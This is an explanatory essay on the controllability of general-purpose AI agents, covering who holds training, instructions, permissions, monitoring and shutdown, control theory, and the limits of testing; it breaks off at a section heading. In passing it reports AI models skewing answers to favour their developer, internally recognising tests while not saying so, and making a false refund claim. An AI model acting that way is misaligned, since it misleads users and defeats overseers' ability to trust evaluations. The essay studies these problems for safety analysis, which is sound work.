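# Controllability of general-purpose AI systems and its implications for security

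## General-purpose AI systems and the people who direct them

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that can perform many different tasks, including tasks their makers did not plan for. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, is the best known. The same system can draft a letter, find a mistake in a spreadsheet or write a working program. Controllability is how far people can make such a system behave as they want and keep it behaving that way. For a chatbot that only answers questions, poor controllability mostly means bad answers. Controllability became a matter of security once companies and governments began to let these systems act, for example by sending messages, moving money or changing network settings. The harm from an unwanted action then depends a good deal on whether the person who notices it can stop it.

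### What developers build

Every general-purpose AI system has a model at its core. A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and produces text. Its output depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each unit in a network of simple calculating units acts on the next. Training sets the weights, rather than engineers writing them by hand.

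The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train general-purpose AI systems. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network. A language model is usually trained to predict the next fragment of a text. The network assigns a probability to every possible fragment, and the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the fragment that came next. That number is close to zero if the probability was close to one, and large if the probability was close to zero. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the number smaller, and repeats the process with the next example. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch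 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting "base model" contains a great deal of information about the world and can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet work well as an assistant.

In fine-tuning, developers adjust a pretrained model's weights again, with less data and for a narrower purpose. They may train the model on chosen examples of good work, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that score highly. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. A polite tone, a refusal to help with a crime and a habit of asking before deleting files all come largely from this stage. But the same experts write that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Developers cannot inspect a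 model after training to see what it learned, so they have only a record of how it behaved in the cases someone tested.

Several of the strongest chess programs also run on learned weights, but they are much narrower than general-purpose AI systems. Their makers can state the goal in one line, the rules fix the legal moves, and the worst outcome is a lost game. An autopilot carries far higher stakes, but engineers can still specify in advance which quantities it controls, within what limits, and when it must return control to the pilot. Nobody can write that kind of specification for a system that accepts any request a person can put into words. Its developers discover some of its capabilities only after they have built it.

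The EU's AI Act puts this breadth into legal language in Article 3(63), which Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes in *General-purpose AI models*. The article defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" however its maker brings it to market, and can become part of "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition doesn't list the tasks, but it mentions training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", meaning that the data themselves supply the right answers, as in the guessing exercise above. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, a phase that usually includes the newest and least familiar models.

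The Act distinguishes models from systems for the sake of legal certainty, according to *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other applications. The distinction matters because one company often makes the model while another builds and runs the system, and the two companies have different means of correcting it.

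### One instruction, followed through

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and using software tools. A tool is any program the system can use, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a company's order database. Developers connect the model to its tools with ordinary software called scaffolding, and somebody decides the agent's permissions, which are the actions it may take with each tool. An agent might have permission to read a mailbox but not to send email from it.

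OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a 2 December 2026 announcement about a line of agents called "dots", gives an everyday example. The agent notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Suppose the owner started this with a single sentence, asking the agent to watch for price drops on recent purchases. The agent would then follow roughly the same steps as any agent of this type.

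The scaffolding gives the model one long text containing the standing instructions from the companies that built and run the system, a list of the available tools, and the owner's request. The model first writes a plan: find the receipts, look up current prices, read the refund rules, and claim the difference. It then writes a tool call, a short structured line that names the mailbox tool and the words to search for. The model only produces text and never accesses the mailbox itself. The scaffolding reads the tool call, checks it against the permissions, and runs the search.

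The scaffolding adds the result, a receipt, to the long text. The model processes the whole text again and outputs the next action, a call to the browser for the shop's product page. The page lists a lower price than the receipt, so the model makes another call to fetch the price-match policy. The next action would be the refund request, but the scaffolding first stops and asks the owner for approval. If the owner agrees, the scaffolding submits the form. If the shop replies with a question, the scaffolding adds the reply to the text and the loop starts again.

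The plan does not bind the agent. The model chooses each action afresh, based on all the text so far, including whatever the shop's website contained, and a surprising result can lead the agent to do something the plan did not mention. The owner approved only one step. The agent did the earlier searches and page visits without anyone watching, which is why people want agents. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, contrasts agents with older software, which "executes predefined instructions". It argues that organisations using agents have to extend their trust from a system's execution "to its judgment".

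### Who holds the means of direction

Control here means setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, which requires ways for a person to direct, check or stop the system. For an agent like the one above, there are five: training, instructions, permissions, monitoring and shutdown.

Developers control training, which has the deepest effect on a model because it changes what the model tends to do in every setting. This also makes it a slow and imprecise way to direct a model. Training a model to correct one customer's problem changes it for every customer. Downstream organisations can sometimes fine-tune a model for their own purposes, but very few could afford to train a leading one themselves.

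A general-purpose AI system receives instructions in three layers. The developer writes general rules, the deploying organisation (the company or public body that puts the system to use) adds its own, and the user makes the request. A shop that builds its customer-service chatbot on another company's model writes the middle layer. Each party can change its own instructions in a minute. But the model receives them as text, like the rest of its input, and how well it follows them depends on its training.

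Permissions are a sturdier form of control because the scaffolding enforces them outside the model. If the software is sound, a blocked action stays blocked whatever text the model produces. The deploying organisation and the user mostly set these permissions. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the launch page from 29 September 2026, lists access, permissions, and the review and approval of actions under the heading "You're always in control". That heading is generous, because the user controls what the agent can access but has much less say over what it tends to do with that access.

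The developer, the deploying organisation and the user can each monitor different things. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for patterns across thousands of customers, but seldom knows what any one of them was trying to achieve. The deploying organisation knows what its refunds ought to look like, and the user sees the result and perhaps a log. Each can also shut down something different: a user can end a task, an organisation can cancel the agent's accounts, and a developer can withdraw a model from everybody at once. A developer can only do this if it has kept the weights private, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall such "open-weight" models, that people can use them outside any monitored environment, and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

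States rarely hold any of the five directly, except where a ministry or an army itself deploys the system, but they can oblige those who do to use them. The Act places this duty on the "provider". According to *obligations on gpai providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, that is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether for payment or free of charge. The European Commission says that if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Agents have no legal category of their own. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the Commission treats them as covered by the rules for models and systems, and where an agent counts as high-risk, its provider will have to keep logs and arrange for human oversight. *The National Law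 Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had delayed these high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

No single party has full control of a general-purpose AI system, partly because training is so expensive that only a few firms can do it. Knowledge is also divided, since the developer cannot know a hospital's procedures and the hospital cannot retrain the model. Customers also have good reasons to keep a developer from reading everything they do. One benefit of this division is that a deploying organisation with its own permissions and logs does not have to rely on the developer's assurances. The drawback is that the party who sees a fault often cannot fix it. For example, an owner who spots an agent's false refund claim can stop that agent but cannot correct the same tendency in other people's agents.

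A developer that uses its own model in-house comes closest to holding every means of control over it. The developer trains the model, instructs it, sets its permissions, monitors it and can switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know least about these systems, so the state's means of control are weakest here. When a model's weights are open, whoever downloads it holds every means of control except the original training, and the developer holds almost none.

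### Agents in late 2026

Agents quickly became ordinary products. In January 2025 the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described them as something many companies were "now investing in". By March 2026 CNAS described long stretches of autonomous operation as increasingly common. OpenAI's dots, which the company calls "always-on", went on sale to individual subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026, and they are enabled by default on its plan for large enterprises.

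The usual measure of what agents can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's "time horizon". For GPT-5, from August 2025, it was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with the rise from two and a quarter hours to forty,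 which is a little over four doublings in fifteen months, although METR changed its set of tasks in between. In February the safety report still cited a doubling time of about seven months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, in human hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can run without help, but agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A supervisor who wanted to follow a week's worth of work step by step could therefore easily need longer than the agent took to do it.

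The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The same models do worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside two AI companies. He finds that at an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This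 gap may be worse for controllability than uniformly weak or uniformly strong performance would be, because agents are now good enough that people hand them long tasks but still fail often enough that someone should supervise them.

A great many people can hand tasks to general-purpose AI systems. OpenAI announced more than one billion active users and two million business customers on 31 July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By then it had also disclosed that models under test had caused a breach at a startup. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users by late September, and in early December DoNews relayed a count of over 100 million paying users in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. As far as anyone can tell, most of them only ask questions and never use an agent. But if one paying user in a hundred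 thousand had an agent do something seriously unwanted in a given week, there would be a thousand cases that week among one company's users.

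## What it means to control an AI system

Whether someone has lost control of an agent depends on what control means, but many people who write about losing control never define it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize this omission in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of states, any of which would satisfy them.

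Suppose a port authority uses AI agents to manage its traffic. One agent assigns ships to berths, another books pilots and tugs, and a third tells haulage firms when to send their lorries. The authority wants ships to wait less than twelve hours on average, and it wants no collisions. Both goals are attainable with some effort. Ensuring that no ship ever waits is impossible, so failing to do it wouldn't mean the authority had lost control. Nor does the authority control the tide by wanting it to come in, since that happens without any effort. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide how reliably it must be met. The authority might accept missing the twelve-hour target one month in ten, but it would hardly accept collisions at that rate.

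This definition concerns what people manage to achieve. Most definitions of "loss of control" are narrower and concern whether people can constrain the AI system itself. If the port's agents start issuing nonsense, and the harbour master switches them off and brings the ships in by radio, the authority has lost control of its agents but kept control of its traffic. If the agents do exactly what they should, but nine ships need tugs and the port owns only two, the authority still controls its agents but has lost control of its traffic. The controllability of the AI system is therefore only one part of control. It matters more as the port gives its agents more of the work and lets go of the staff who could do it by radio.

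This definition is broad. Chin and colleagues count a lorry driver with failed brakes and a deadlocked government as having lost some control, and they think AI systems far short of superhuman ability can cause the same kind of loss. That seems right, but it means that the statement "they lost control" is nearly useless to a security official unless the official also knows who lost control and over which goal.

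Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control. People must be able to set and reset goals. The system they use must have a working control loop and enough variety, which is roughly the range of responses it can make. The goals of its parts must also be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole.

### Setting goals and acting on them

Goals form a hierarchy. The port authority wants to run a safe and solvent port, so it aims for short waits, and it therefore wants a particular tanker at berth four by six in the morning. When a storm closes the channel, the goals near the bottom have to change to protect the ones near the top. If the agents still have standing instructions to minimise waiting, they may keep bunching ships at the harbour mouth and endanger the port. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who refuses to leave his planned route to the airport, misses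 the flight and loses the whole holiday. To reset a goal at the port, somebody on the night shift needs both the authority and the login to change the agents' instructions, and the agents then have to follow the new instruction over whatever else is in their text.

The control loop repeats sensing, decision-making and intervention for as long as the goal stands. Each step can fail separately. The port's sensors might miss small fishing boats, its agents might read ships' positions correctly but plan badly, or a sound order might reach a ship after it has begun its turn. Chin and colleagues cite a real case of failed decision-making. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

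The port needs two of these loops. The agents use one to control the ships, and the staff use the other to control the agents, watching what they do and stepping in when they do it badly. The staff's loop is much slower. The cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby thought every good regulator needs a model of the thing it regulates, and the staff do not have a good model of the agents. The harbour master knows fairly well how a loaded tanker responds to the rudder, but she has little idea how an agent will respond to an instruction it has not seen before, and its developer may not know much more.

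### What engineers mean by "controllable"

Control engineers have a much more exact notion, and it is worth working through because it shows what a proof of controllability looks like. They describe a system by its state x, a list of n numbers that changes at each time step according to

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

The matrix A describes what the system does without input, u is the operator's input, and the matrix B describes how that input affects each part of the state. *Optimal trajectory tracking* (2016) defines the continuous-time version of this system as controllable if, for any starting state and any final state, some input takes the system from one to the other in finite time.

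The engineer Rudolf Kalman found a test for controllability. The columns B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B are placed side by side to form a matrix, and the system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that it contains n independent columns. Kalman proved this in 1960 for both continuous time and time in steps, according to *Controllability, Observability, Realizability, and Stability of Dynamic Linear Systems* (2009). If a system starts at zero, the operator can move it to any multiple of B in one step. In two steps, the operator can move it to any combination of B and AB, because A acts on the result of the first input while the operator adds a second. If the columns do not span the whole space, no sequence of inputs can move the system in some directions. Higher powers of A add no new directions after the first n columns.

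Suppose a model of the port has two variables, the length of the queue of ships and the number of errors in the cargo records. The queue stays the same unless someone acts, while every ten errors cause one more each day, so A = diag(1, 1.1). The operator has one control, which affects only the queue, so B = (1, 0). AB is then also (1, 0), and the matrix [B AB] has rank 1. The system is not controllable, because that would require rank 2. The operator can set the queue to any length, but the errors grow by 10% a day whatever she does, and 100 of them become about 1,080 after 25 days.

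If the lever also affected the errors, so that B = (1, 1), then AB would be (1, 1.1), the rank would be 2, and one lever would be enough to control both variables. But Kalman's test doesn't measure how large an input the operator needs. To clear 100 errors in two days and leave the queue at zero, she would need an input of −1,210 on the first day and +1,210 on the second, which no real port could supply. Failing the test is dangerous when a part of the system that no lever affects is growing, but it can also be harmless. If errors shrank by 10% a day, the operator still couldn't affect them, but about seven of the 100 would remain after 25 days.

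Some of this carries over to AI models. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, point out that engineers made jet engines and chemical plants dependable without fully describing them, by measuring a few important quantities and continually correcting them. So poor understanding of a model's internals doesn't by itself rule out control. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat retraining as slow feedback and run-time correction as fast feedback. They want much more run-time correction because no training run can cover every situation a model will meet in use.

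Kalman's test itself cannot be applied to a language model, because nobody can write down the model's matrices A and B. Amo Alonso and Pavone attribute this to the models' billions or trillions of parameters, their strong nonlinearity, and their nested processes, which run at different speeds. The target state is also hard to specify. An engineer can give a reactor's target temperature as a number, but nobody has mapped a space in which "handles the captain's complaint sensibly" is a point.

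One can still estimate controllability from the outside. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) treats a conversation with a model as the system, the user's prompts as the input, and some measurable feature of the reply as the output. The reachable set is every value of that feature that some prompts can produce from a given opening. The model is controllable over a range of values if all of them can be reached from every opening. In practice, *GenCtrl* uses a weaker version that requires this only for nearly every opening. It estimates the reachable sets by sampling. If the feature has N possible values, the number of samples needed for confidence 1 − δ of having seen every value that occurs with probability at least p is at least the larger of N and ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p).

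With ten possible values, a minimum probability p of one in ten, and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires 51 samples. With two values, "safe" and "unsafe", and a p of one in a million, it requires about 3.7 million. The guarantee does not cover values rarer than p, and if a system gave one reply to each of a billion users, about a thousand of them would get a one-in-a-million reply.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for text of a given formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and told them after each attempt how far off they had been. Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, two were, though they tended to overshoot the target before reaching it. Within one model family, larger models were more controllable, but even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking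 at random. When asked for a specific number of objects, from 0 to 20, on a white background, the best image model was typically off by three or four.

These were small models, and leading ones would presumably do much better at formality. The method has a limit that seems more lasting. Its guarantees hold only for the kind of prompts, the openings and the measurement that the tester chose, and Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantees do not transfer to others. Unlike Kalman's test, which covers every state of a system, this method therefore covers only one task at a time.

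### Enough responses

Even a working control loop fails if it has too few responses for the disturbances it meets. Ashby formalized this as the law of requisite variety. Suppose twelve kinds of disturbance can hit the port, such as fog, a broken crane or a late pilot, and the traffic agent can respond in three ways: proceed, delay or divert. Suppose also that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so the three responses together can produce it for at most three. The twelve disturbances therefore lead to at least four different outcomes, whatever the agent chooses. If the port authority accepts only one outcome, the agent can achieve it for at most three disturbances, and would need twelve responses to achieve it for all twelve.

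*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an explanation of Ashby's principle, gives the general form as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of disturbances, responses and outcomes, expressed as logarithms, so dividing twelve by three becomes a subtraction. K is buffering, or anything that absorbs disturbances before they need a response. A wide harbour basin is a buffer because a ship can drift a little in it without hitting anything.

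The port may also have responses available that it never uses, such as a spare tug that the booking agent has no permission to call. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. The spare tug adds nothing to the port's effective variety. Control also depends on timing, so a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year cannot keep a room warm, however powerful the boiler.

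Much of the appeal of general-purpose AI systems lies in their variety, since an agent can respond to disturbances that nobody listed in advance. But the agents also cause disturbances for the staff who supervise them, and the staff may have only three responses: approve, reject and stop. Ashby's law implies that three responses are too few to control many kinds of disturbance, but it assumes that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. A working stop button breaks that assumption because it turns every kind of misbehaviour into the same outcome, a halted agent. Staff can therefore control what the agent does next with a single response, though a halted agent does none of the work it was deployed to do.

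*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Ashby at length on another limit. A regulator that learns about disturbances only through the errors they cause can never be perfect, because if it prevented every error it would learn nothing. A port that learns of its agents' faults only from angry captains is a regulator of this kind, and it needs some way to detect faults before captains complain.

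### Goals that pull apart

Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if acting on one helps achieve the other, and misaligned if acting on one puts the other at risk. They treat an AI agent as having goals if it behaves as though it does, and make no claim about whether it is conscious. Misalignment can occur between levels or between agents on the same level. For example, a port authority wants short waits, but a tug agent instructed to save fuel may leave ships at anchor until it can move several in one trip. A berth agent and the tug agent might each serve the authority reasonably well alone but still disrupt each other's plans. Many goals don't affect each other at all. A delivery company has no reason to care that a driver wants to learn the guitar, as long as he practises after work.

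Enforcing alignment usually reduces variety. The authority could forbid the tug agent to move any ship without the harbour master's consent. That would keep the agent's goals in line with hers, but the agent could not help a ship dragging its anchor in a sudden gale until she answered its call. Many employers face the same problem and give up some control over details to keep control of results, much as a shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without controlling individual sheep.

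This is one reason Chin and colleagues think nobody ever has absolute control. Every loop can break, no set of responses covers every disturbance, and anyone who works through others gives them some power.

### Orders, intentions and delegation

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how much is handed over to the system, using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet and drives on to the next rest stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) renames this third kind intention-based control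 to distinguish it from alignment in general, and that is the better name. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from some exercise.

Yampolskiy argues that safety and control trade off along this scale. Literal obedience leaves people in charge, but it is dangerous because people give careless, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders. Full delegation might protect people from their own mistakes, but it puts the machine in charge, which he thinks is also unsafe if its values differ from theirs. The kinds of control in between give up some of each. "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both", he writes, and he argues that full control is impossible in principle.

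He also gives a short proof that explicit control cannot be complete. Suppose a system is ordered to disobey. If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. The proof is valid, but its result is modest, because a soldier or a ship's pilot could not carry out that order either, and we still consider captains to have control over their crews.

If control means getting one's goals, a car that heads for the hard shoulder when its passenger shouts "stop" gives her more control than one that brakes in the fast lane. It is also safer, so safety and control improve together at this end of the scale. Further along, the car that drives to the gym may do her good, but she loses control because she no longer sets the goal. The region between the rest stop and the gym is large and unclear. There, the system guesses what people want, mostly correctly, and they gradually stop telling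 it. The port authority would enter this region if its agents began to choose which shipping lines to favour because they had inferred, perhaps rightly, that the authority cared most about revenue.

### Alignment, oversight, containment and prediction

People often use "control" interchangeably with "alignment", "oversight" and "containment", which are means of achieving it. Alignment means that a system pursues what a given party intends it to pursue. Oversight means that people watch the system's behaviour and have the knowledge and power to correct it. Containment limits what the system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. A port that uses an AI system could have any one of these without controlling the system.

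Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer's intentions is sufficient for control, because "a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable", but this is true only if the system keeps following those intentions when they change. For example, a port's traffic system might pursue exactly what the port authority intended when the system was trained. If the authority later wanted something else, it could not stop the system or reset its goal. Until then, the system would behave identically to one that follows the authority's current intentions, so nobody could tell the two apart from their daily work. This is a good reason to insist on a working stop button even for a system that seems aligned.

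Alignment is not necessary for control either. An agent that would keep every ship waiting to save fuel does little harm if it can only choose among timetables that a person has already approved. Uuk and colleagues accept that safety measures can control an unaligned system in this way. They add that the measures needed depend on the system's capabilities, and that researchers dispute whether any would be enough for a very capable one.

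An AI system can be contained even if nobody can steer it. If the traffic system ran on a computer with no network connection and could only print its berth plans on paper, it would be fully contained and endanger no ships, as long as the staff ignored the plans. But if nobody could get it to print a sensible plan, the port would get no work out of it. This arrangement may suit a laboratory that is studying a suspicious model, but a port would soon want to connect the system to something. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires are at best temporary measures against a superintelligent system. They are much more useful against the systems that ports can buy today.

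Oversight of an AI system can exist in name only. A harbour master who has to approve 400 decisions an hour made by AI agents has nine seconds for each. She is hardly overseeing them, because she can't learn enough in that time to correct anything. Chin and colleagues describe the same failure in a factory, where a person oversees an assembly process too complex for him, cannot decide what to do, and predictably does nothing. If the harbour master had all day for each decision, she could reject every bad plan, but the ships would still be waiting if the agents never came up with a good one.

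Predicting what a system will do is different from controlling it, and people can do one without the other. Uuk and colleagues combine the two when they describe loss of control as developers no longer being able to "reliably predict or steer" a system. The operator in the linear example could predict the exact number of errors on any future day but could do nothing about it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees even though nobody can say at what minute it will switch on next Thursday. People can control an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it, provided that the feedback loop works and none of the possible actions is a disaster in itself. Those conditions are hard to meet for an agent with access to a payment system or a lock gate.

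All of these also depend on whose control is in question. Uuk and colleagues consider control from the developer's perspective, and note that a model that is well aligned with its developer may be less controllable for its users because it refuses some of their instructions. The port authority is a user, so if the agents decline to route a ship because of a rule the developer wrote for other customers, the authority has slightly less control even though the developer's control is working as intended.

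### Did anyone have control to begin with?

Some critics reject the assumption that people control technology in the first place. "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have", writes the engineer Edward A. Lee (2021) in *Are We Losing Control?* After forty years of designing software, Lee came to believe that the available tools, libraries and programming languages had shaped his programs more than his own decisions had, and that users then determined which programs remained in use. He compares this process to the French philosopher Alain's claim that the sea designs the fishing boats of Brittany, since builders copy the boats that come back. Lee also questions who "we" are, and finds the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything absurd. In *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) returns to the argument that technology and society evolve together, and that people's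 deliberate decisions are only part of the process.

This is a persuasive account of how technologies spread. No one chose, in any ordinary sense, to make ports depend on AI agents. But it doesn't follow that a particular port authority has no control over its own agents, any more than the evolution of boats shows that a skipper can't steer. Lee concludes that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. Chin and colleagues would call that control, and they reply the same way to a similar critique from social theory by Watson and Brezovec, who would replace control with "attunement". A delivery company manages its drivers by observing how the system works and shaping the conditions around it, and if the parcels reliably arrive, the company is in control in the relevant sense. Lee's question about who "we" are is harder to answer. A port authority has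 a board that can set a goal, but humanity has no such body, so anyone who talks of humanity losing control has to explain how humanity ever set goals.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm doubts that control is always good. According to Chin and colleagues, he argues that self-control is usually good but control over other people is not, slavery being the clearest example, so some forms of control over AI systems may also be wrong. They cite Vacek's reply that control over AI should be limited yet considerable. Chin and colleagues reply that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. The worry seems remote for the port's scheduling agents, since few people believe that switching off a berth planner wrongs it. It would be more serious if there were good evidence that some AI systems have interests of their own.

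A version of Nyholm's point holds whatever the moral standing of machines. An AI system that obeys perfectly gives its controller more power over other people, and the controller may be a thief or a tyrant. Yampolskiy argues that either malicious people can control the system, which makes it unsafe, or they can't, in which case the rest of humanity has lost some control of it too. This slightly overstates the problem, because permissions can let the harbour master close the port while preventing a hacker from doing so. But permissions only determine who can give orders, so they don't stop a harbour master who takes bribes from misusing the system.

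## Why generality makes behaviour harder to steer

An honest harbour master with every permission she needs can still get behaviour she doesn't want, because sooner or later her agents will face a situation that their developer never had in mind. This is likelier with a general-purpose system than with the software that runs a crane. The argument goes like this:

1. A general-purpose system meets situations that nobody listed in advance.
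2. Training and testing cover only samples of those situations.
3. Everywhere else, the system's behaviour depends on what it inferred from the samples.
4. So good conduct in tests does not guarantee good conduct in use.

Tests can't strictly guarantee how a bridge or an AI system will behave in untested conditions. But an engineer who has loaded a bridge with forty tonnes can be confident that it will hold thirty, because a lighter load strains the steel less. The main dispute is whether anything similar holds for AI systems, so that good behaviour in one situation is strong evidence of good behaviour in the next.

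### Situations nobody listed

Anthropic publishes a long description of the values it wants its Claude models to have, but it accepts in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of conversations a day. An earlier Anthropic analysis of 700,000 conversations found more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's answers. That count may overstate the variety, because the company has since compressed the values into four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. But such a summary leaves out the oddities that a tester most needs to know about.

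Qureshi's write-up of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans gives an example from Evans's research. When asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its developer. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. Anyone can test for this now, but few people listing situations to check would have thought to include a user who might invest in the developer.

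Generality makes behaviour harder to steer because what counts as good conduct changes with the situation. For example, forwarding a captain's complaint to head office is helpful if he asked for that, but otherwise it breaches his confidence. Novelty alone doesn't cause this difficulty, since a chess program can handle new positions in almost every game because its goal never changes.

### How much a sample can cover

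Twenty yes-or-no questions might describe a situation at the port, such as whether it is night, whether there is fog, whether the ship carries fuel and whether the message came from a known address. Each question doubles the number of possible combinations, so twenty give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If the port authority runs 10,000 different tests, it covers 0.95% of the combinations. With thirty questions there would be over a billion combinations, and the same tests would cover less than a thousandth of one percent.

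Testing is less hopeless than these percentages suggest, because most failures probably don't depend on all twenty answers. Suppose the tester picks combinations at random, and the agent fails whenever there is fog, the ship carries fuel and the sender is unknown. One situation in eight meets those conditions, so about 1,250 of the tests would reveal the failure. If the failure needed ten particular answers, about ten tests would still reveal it, and the chance of missing it would be less than one in 10,000. If it needed all twenty, the chance of finding it would be under 1%. Random testing therefore works well for failures with simple triggers but rarely finds those with very specific ones. Nobody knows how many features a typical failure of a general-purpose system depends on, and an attacker will look for failures with very specific triggers.

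If a tester draws 10,000 situations independently from those the agent will really meet, and the agent handles all of them correctly, the tests rule out only failure rates above about 0.03% at 95% confidence. This is because an agent with a true failure rate of p would pass every test with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. At that rate, a billion similar uses would produce 300,000 failures, and a port whose agents make 400 decisions an hour around the clock would have about 1,050 failures a year. The true number may well be zero, but 10,000 clean tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses at the same confidence, the tester would need about three billion clean tests.

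A failure rate of 0.03% would be excellent for booking tugs, but unacceptable if each failure meant opening a lock gate with a ship in the wrong place.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and neither is usually true. A tester learns much less from 10,000 rewordings of one scenario than from 10,000 separate scenarios. Results also don't carry over well from one kind of test to another. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared how various OpenAI models ranked on many alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. That is higher than chance would produce, so the tests measure something in common, but a model's score on one test is weak evidence about its score on another.

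Sometimes the model can also tell a test from real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to turn a model's internal activity into readable text. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used this method and found cases where the internal activity indicated that the model took the situation for a test, although its output didn't mention this. If a model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested, no number of tests will show how it behaves in real use.

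Some situations are also too dangerous to test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates safe inputs from "dangerous inputs", where an AI system that went against its instructions could succeed. A tester can give an agent control of a simulated port, but nobody will give it control of a real one to find out whether it would cause damage. Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies they assessed gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use, and they think responsible researchers may never be able to get such grounds for the most dangerous behaviour.

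### What a model infers from its examples

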